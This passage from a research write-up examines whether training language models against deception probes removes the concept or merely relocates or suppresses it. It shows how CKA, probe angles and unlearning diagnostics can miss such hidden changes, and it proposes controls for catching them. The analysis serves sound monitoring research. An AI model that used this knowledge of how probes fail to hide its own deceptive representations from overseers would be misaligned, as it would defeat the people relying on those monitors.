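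The probe's weights may also point in the wrong direction. In the worked example from the previous section, the classes centre on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the second axis is noisier, so the best probe has weights proportional to (1, 0.25). Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the second axis. Ablating the probe's direction reduces the gap between the classes on that axis from 2 to 1.41, a reduction that may be too small to change the behaviour. Ablating the difference of means closes the gap completely. Experimenters who fit a logistic probe should therefore ablate the difference of means as well.

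Jayabahu notes that, in the secret-bit game, fitting on both allies and rivals rules out a probe for the prescribed answer but does not single out one direction for the true bit. Many directions can classify the questions perfectly, and the model need not use the one the fitting procedure returns. Steering the instructed Gemma with the mixed probe's direction had the weaker effect on its answers, even though that probe was the better detector of the true bit.

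The evaluation may also be too small to detect an effect of the ablation. If a model lies on 40 of 100 prompts, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real fall of 10 points could easily look like noise. An experimenter who reports no effect should give a confidence interval and show that the same ablation changes behaviour in a model known to depend on the direction.

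## Representation similarity and the angle between old and new directions

Ablation requires running the model again for every direction tested. Two other comparisons take less compute because they need only stored activations. CKA measures how similar two models' activations are on the same texts, and a cosine measures the angle between the old probe's weight vector and the new one's. A high CKA does not necessarily mean that training changed little, nor does a large angle necessarily mean that the concept moved.

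### How CKA works

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought centered kernel alignment (CKA) into the study of neural networks. CKA measures how similar the activations for each pair of examples are within each network, then compares the two networks' patterns of similarity. The two networks' activation vectors can therefore have different numbers of dimensions.

Run *n* texts through both models. Let *X* hold the first model's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate, and let *Y* hold the second model's. Subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA, in the form that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives, is

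CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The entries of *X*ᵀ*Y* are proportional to the covariances between the two models' coordinates.

Adding the same vector to every activation, rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change CKA. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) chose CKA in *POUR* because it is unaffected by rotation and scale, which can differ between networks simply because their random starting weights differed.

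A model trained against a probe starts from the original model's weights, so its coordinates still correspond to the original's, and shifts and rotations are real effects of training. Translation and relocation consist of these shifts and rotations. CKA is unaffected by them, so it misses the changes that the experimenter wants to detect.

### Four outcomes with nearly the same score

Suppose there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a concept axis has the value 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, so its variance is 1. Nine other axes, unrelated to the concept or to each other, have variance 10 each. An eleventh axis is always zero, except in the suppression case, where it starts as a copy of the concept axis. The frozen probe uses only the concept axis.

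| Outcome | Change to the activations | Frozen AUROC | Fresh AUROC | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Every text moves by −3 on the concept axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relocation | The concept moves to the empty axis | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppression along one axis | The concept axis becomes flat, the copy remains | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9994 |
| Removal | The concept axis becomes flat, with no copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9994 |

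For removal, the squared covariances between the models sum to 9 × 10² = 900, and CKA is

900 / (√901 × √900) = 0.9994

The concept axis held 1.1% of the total variance, but CKA squares the variances, so the axis counts for only one part in 901. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of a perturbed component, and compares it with normalised Bures similarity, which depends on that variance linearly. In this example, normalised Bures similarity falls to 0.9945, a larger drop than CKA's but still easy to mistake for no change.

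The same thing happens with real activations. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and fitted probes to what was left. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining distance, detected it with about 85% gone, when accuracy was 70%. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), keeping only the top 300 components left CKA at 0.972 for image representations and 0.993 for language ones. A concept carried entirely by the discarded components would have been lost with little effect on the score.

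A low CKA is also hard to interpret. If training stretched one of the nine unrelated axes in the example tenfold, CKA would fall to 0.36, even though the concept axis would be unchanged and both probes would still have an AUROC of 1. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered several layers to reach CKA values they had chosen in advance, while hardly changing the network's behavior.

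CKA also depends on the number of texts. For two sets of unrelated random activations with *p* coordinates of equal variance, measured on *n* texts, CKA is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.95 with 4,096 coordinates and 200 texts. The effect is smaller in language models, whose activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it can still inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and experimenters with few texts should use a corrected version.

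### Measuring the concept directly

Class means are more informative, because they isolate the part of the activations that distinguishes positives from negatives. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ be the means of positives and negatives in the original model, and *μ*₁′ and *μ*₀′ the means for the same texts in the trained one. Two quantities describe the change:

shared shift = ½[(*μ*₁′ − *μ*₁) + (*μ*₀′ − *μ*₀)]

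separation: *δ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ before training, *δ*′ = *μ*₁′ − *μ*₀′ after

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, these distinguish all four outcomes:

| Outcome | Shared shift | *δ* | *δ*′ | Cosine of *δ* and *δ*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (−3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Relocation | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Suppression along one axis | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.71 |
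| Removal | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | Undefined |

The length of *δ*′ is informative only relative to the spread within each class, since halving both leaves a probe's AUROC unchanged. An intermediate cosine could come from suppression or from partial relocation. Equal class means do not rule out a nonlinear code.

Experimenters who still want to use CKA should choose texts that differ mainly in the concept, such as the same statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction. If such texts reduced the variance of the nine unrelated axes from 10 to 0.1, CKA would fall to 0.29 after removal and 0.99 after suppression, but would still be 1 after translation or relocation. Computing CKA on the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations would be a mistake, because centring would subtract the average difference.

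### Suppressed and deleted knowledge in unlearning research

Researchers who study unlearning have used these measures more than anyone training against probes. Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, asked whether it deletes the knowledge or only suppresses it, and compared models before and after with four diagnostics:

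- PCA similarity is the cosine between the direction of greatest variance in the original model's activations and the corresponding direction in the changed model's.
- PCA shift is the distance that the average activation moves along the original model's two directions of greatest variance.
- CKA compares the activations layer by layer.
- Diagonal Fisher information is the average squared gradient with respect to each weight, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to that weight.

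They also averaged the PCA shift over layers to get the mean PCA distance. In one experiment, they applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, using gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on the forget set to see whether its performance recovered. Its accuracy on that set was originally 78.9%.

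| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy collapsed in all three cases but recovered in two. The mean PCA distance separated the two recoverable cases from the third before any relearning. CKA stayed near 1 in the recoverable cases and remained low in the third. Xu and colleagues conclude that lost performance often reflects suppression, and that small changes near the model's output can ruin its accuracy while leaving deeper representations intact.

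The third model's large PCA distance indicated that the model was broken, not that it had forgotten selectively, because its accuracy on data it was supposed to keep was 1.8% after relearning, compared with 65.5% originally. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to cause lasting, targeted forgetting. After relearning on unrelated text, accuracy on the forget set rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%. But that relearning used none of the forgotten data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

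Recovery after training on the forget set is also ambiguous, because the model might be learning the material again. Some of their relearned models scored higher on it than the original had. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, addressed this by also measuring how quickly networks that had never seen the forgotten data learned it. They gave each image classifier five images of a forgotten class. Seven of ten networks that had never trained on the class reached 90% accuracy on it, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. Networks that had unlearned the class with a method called SSD needed 25 to 35 passes, which suggests that they had kept something useful.

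For a model trained against a probe, PCA shift is the only one of the four diagnostics that measures a translation directly, and it does so along only two directions. In the eleven-axis example, the shift of −3 is at right angles to every high-variance axis, so PCA shift would be zero. PCA similarity has the further weakness that the top direction becomes unstable when the two largest variances are close, as follows from the bound that Xu and colleagues give. With nine axes of equal variance, the top direction would be arbitrary. Fisher information concerns the weights' effect on the output and is defined without reference to the concept. Xu and colleagues say that no single metric can certify lasting unlearning, and they recommend combining these measures with behaviour and relearning tests. The Llama checkpoints that became harmful again after 400 harmless conversations had in effect failed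 a relearning test.

### What a retrained model adds

Unlearning has a clear target, which is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Researchers can build this model by retraining from scratch, at least for small networks. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) did this in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* after removing 100 of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large image collection. Several unlearned networks looked close to the retrained one in accuracy, but their representations were all more similar to the original network's, as measured by CKA.

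Yong and colleagues measured how much CKA varies between equally valid references by training ten reference networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, without one of its ten classes. On images of the forgotten class, CKA between pairs of these networks ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. They also fitted a fresh linear classifier to the last layer before each network's output, using all the original labels. The table gives results for the forgotten class.

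| Network | Accuracy of its own output | Average CKA with the references | Accuracy of a fresh linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

CKA and the fresh classifier rank different methods first. SCRUB nearly matches the retrained network on the fresh-classifier test, but its CKA with the references is lower than the original network's. POUR-P has the highest CKA of these three methods, but the class is easiest for a fresh classifier to recover from its activations. POUR-P projects only one direction out of the activations, the output layer's weight vector for the class, so a fresh classifier could still use other directions.

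The retrained network's 45.1% is also far above the 10% expected from guessing, so a network that never trained on the class still has features that help a new classifier recognise it. A fresh probe that works after unlearning, or after training against a probe, may therefore detect no more than it would in a model that never had the problem.

CKA also depends on the choice of layer and inputs. In the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues compared, even the original network, which had unlearned nothing, scored about 0.9 against a retrained one. In the last layer, on images of the classes to be kept, the original scored 0.916 and another retrained network scored 0.926. The gap was wide only on images of the forgotten class, where the original scored 0.580 and the other retrained network scored 0.800. Averaging over all layers and inputs would have largely hidden this gap.

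Yong and colleagues also prove that two networks can have identical outputs but different representations. Their proof shifts one class, the forget set, by adding to each of its activations a constant vector that does not change the output layer's result. CKA computed on the forget set alone would be exactly 1, because centring removes the constant, but the shift would be visible in the class means.

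Training against a probe usually has no such reference. Deception does not come from an identifiable set of documents that someone could leave out, and nobody knows what the same model's activations would look like without it. Experimenters who planted the behaviour themselves can use a copy of the model saved beforehand as an approximate reference. Otherwise, they can at least measure ordinary variation by repeating the training several times with the probe term switched off, or with a random direction in place of the probe's. A CKA of 0.97 after training against the probe would mean little if these control runs also scored 0.97.

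### Equally good probes can point in different directions

The angle between the weight vectors of the old and new probes depends heavily on the sample used to fit each probe, although it seems a more direct measure than representation similarity because it concerns only the concept. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes were all fitted to one unchanged model, yet the cosines between them averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, which corresponds to angles of roughly 70 to 80 degrees. The probes were more alike than random directions, which in about 1,000 dimensions usually have cosines within 0.06 of zero. But an experimenter who fitted one of these probes before training and another afterwards could have found a 75-degree angle even if the model had not changed.

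Wehner and Fritz suggest that the samples emphasised different aspects of toxicity, that many directions classify about equally well, and that fitting settled in different local minima. The last explanation cannot be right if the fits converged, because logistic regression with their penalty on large weights has only one minimum.

Two probes can classify equally well despite a low cosine between their directions, because the cosine counts every axis equally, including axes along which the activations hardly vary. For the round clouds centred at 1 and −1 on the first axis, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.921. Suppose we add two axes with a variance of only 0.01 and no information about the concept. Probes with weights (1, √3, 0) and (1, 0, √3) then have a cosine of 0.25, but each has an AUROC of 0.918, and their scores on the same texts have a correlation of 0.985. Reporting this correlation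 alongside the angle would show whether two probes score texts differently.

A probe can also rotate because the noise changed. In the worked example from the section on projection, the best probe's weights are proportional to (1, 0.25) because the second axis is noisier. If training swapped the two noise variances, the best weights would be proportional to (0.25, 1), a rotation of 62 degrees, even though the class means had not moved. Experimenters should therefore measure the angle between the old and new differences between class means, as well as the angle between the fitted weights.

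### A split-half baseline

To account for sampling error, experimenters measure how closely two estimates of the same direction agree when the model has not changed. They split the labelled texts in half at random, fit a direction to each half on the same model and layer, and take the cosine between the two directions.

Henry (2026) did this in *Geometric Evolution Maps* for concepts such as deception, sentiment and negation, using about 250 sentence pairs per concept. The directions were differences of means. In seven models the cosine was between 0.966 and 0.975, with an average of 0.970 (an angle of 14 degrees). In an eighth model, Gemma-2-2B, it was only 0.760 (about 41 degrees), so a baseline from one model may not hold for another.

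Henry studied how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer within a model. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which a concept forms was 0.285, far below the baseline. But Henry measured the baseline at the layer where the classes were furthest apart, and notes that it might be lower at the first layer of the range, where the direction is harder to estimate. The same problem arises after training against a probe, because the training may have weakened the concept. The baseline therefore needs to be measured on both the original and the trained model.

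If *r* is the split-half cosine in the original model and *r*′ the one in the trained model, a rough correction for sampling error is

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(*r* *r*′)

This correction assumes that the old and new directions come from separate samples, each the size of one half. If *r* and *r*′ are both 0.25, an observed cosine of 0.25 corrects to 1, so there is no evidence of rotation. If both are 0.970, the same observed cosine corrects to 0.26, so nearly all of the angle reflects real rotation. Directions fitted to the full sample agree somewhat better than those fitted to halves. Their agreement is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which raises 0.970 to 0.985.

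Henry uses absolute values of cosines, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation. A comparison between a frozen probe and a fresh one should keep the sign, because a reversed direction gives the frozen probe an AUROC below 0.5.

### The 90-degree rotation

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from the initial one, which is a cosine of zero. That would be a clear change in direction if the baseline were like Henry's 14 degrees. It would be much less striking with a baseline like Wehner and Fritz's 75 degrees, although a cosine of zero would still be below the whole range of cosines they found.

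Neither baseline applies directly, because the experimenters refitted the probes on the same labelled replies each time. If the model had stayed the same, a full refit should have returned almost the same probe. The angle therefore probably reflects some change in the activations, though the change may be small. When probes fitted to two halves of the sample have very different directions, many directions fit almost equally well, and a slight change in the activations can shift the best fit from one to another.

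Two controls would help interpret the angle. The first runs the same refitting schedule on a model whose weights don't change, to measure any drift from the fitting itself. The second runs it on a model trained for the same number of updates without the probe loss. A split-half test at the start and end would show how precisely the replies determine the direction.

Even a real 90-degree rotation would not establish that training relocated the concept. If training instead suppressed the concept along one axis, the refitted probe could turn just as far, to a perpendicular axis that already carried the concept. Running the final refitted probe on the original model, as in the first section, would help distinguish relocation from suppression.
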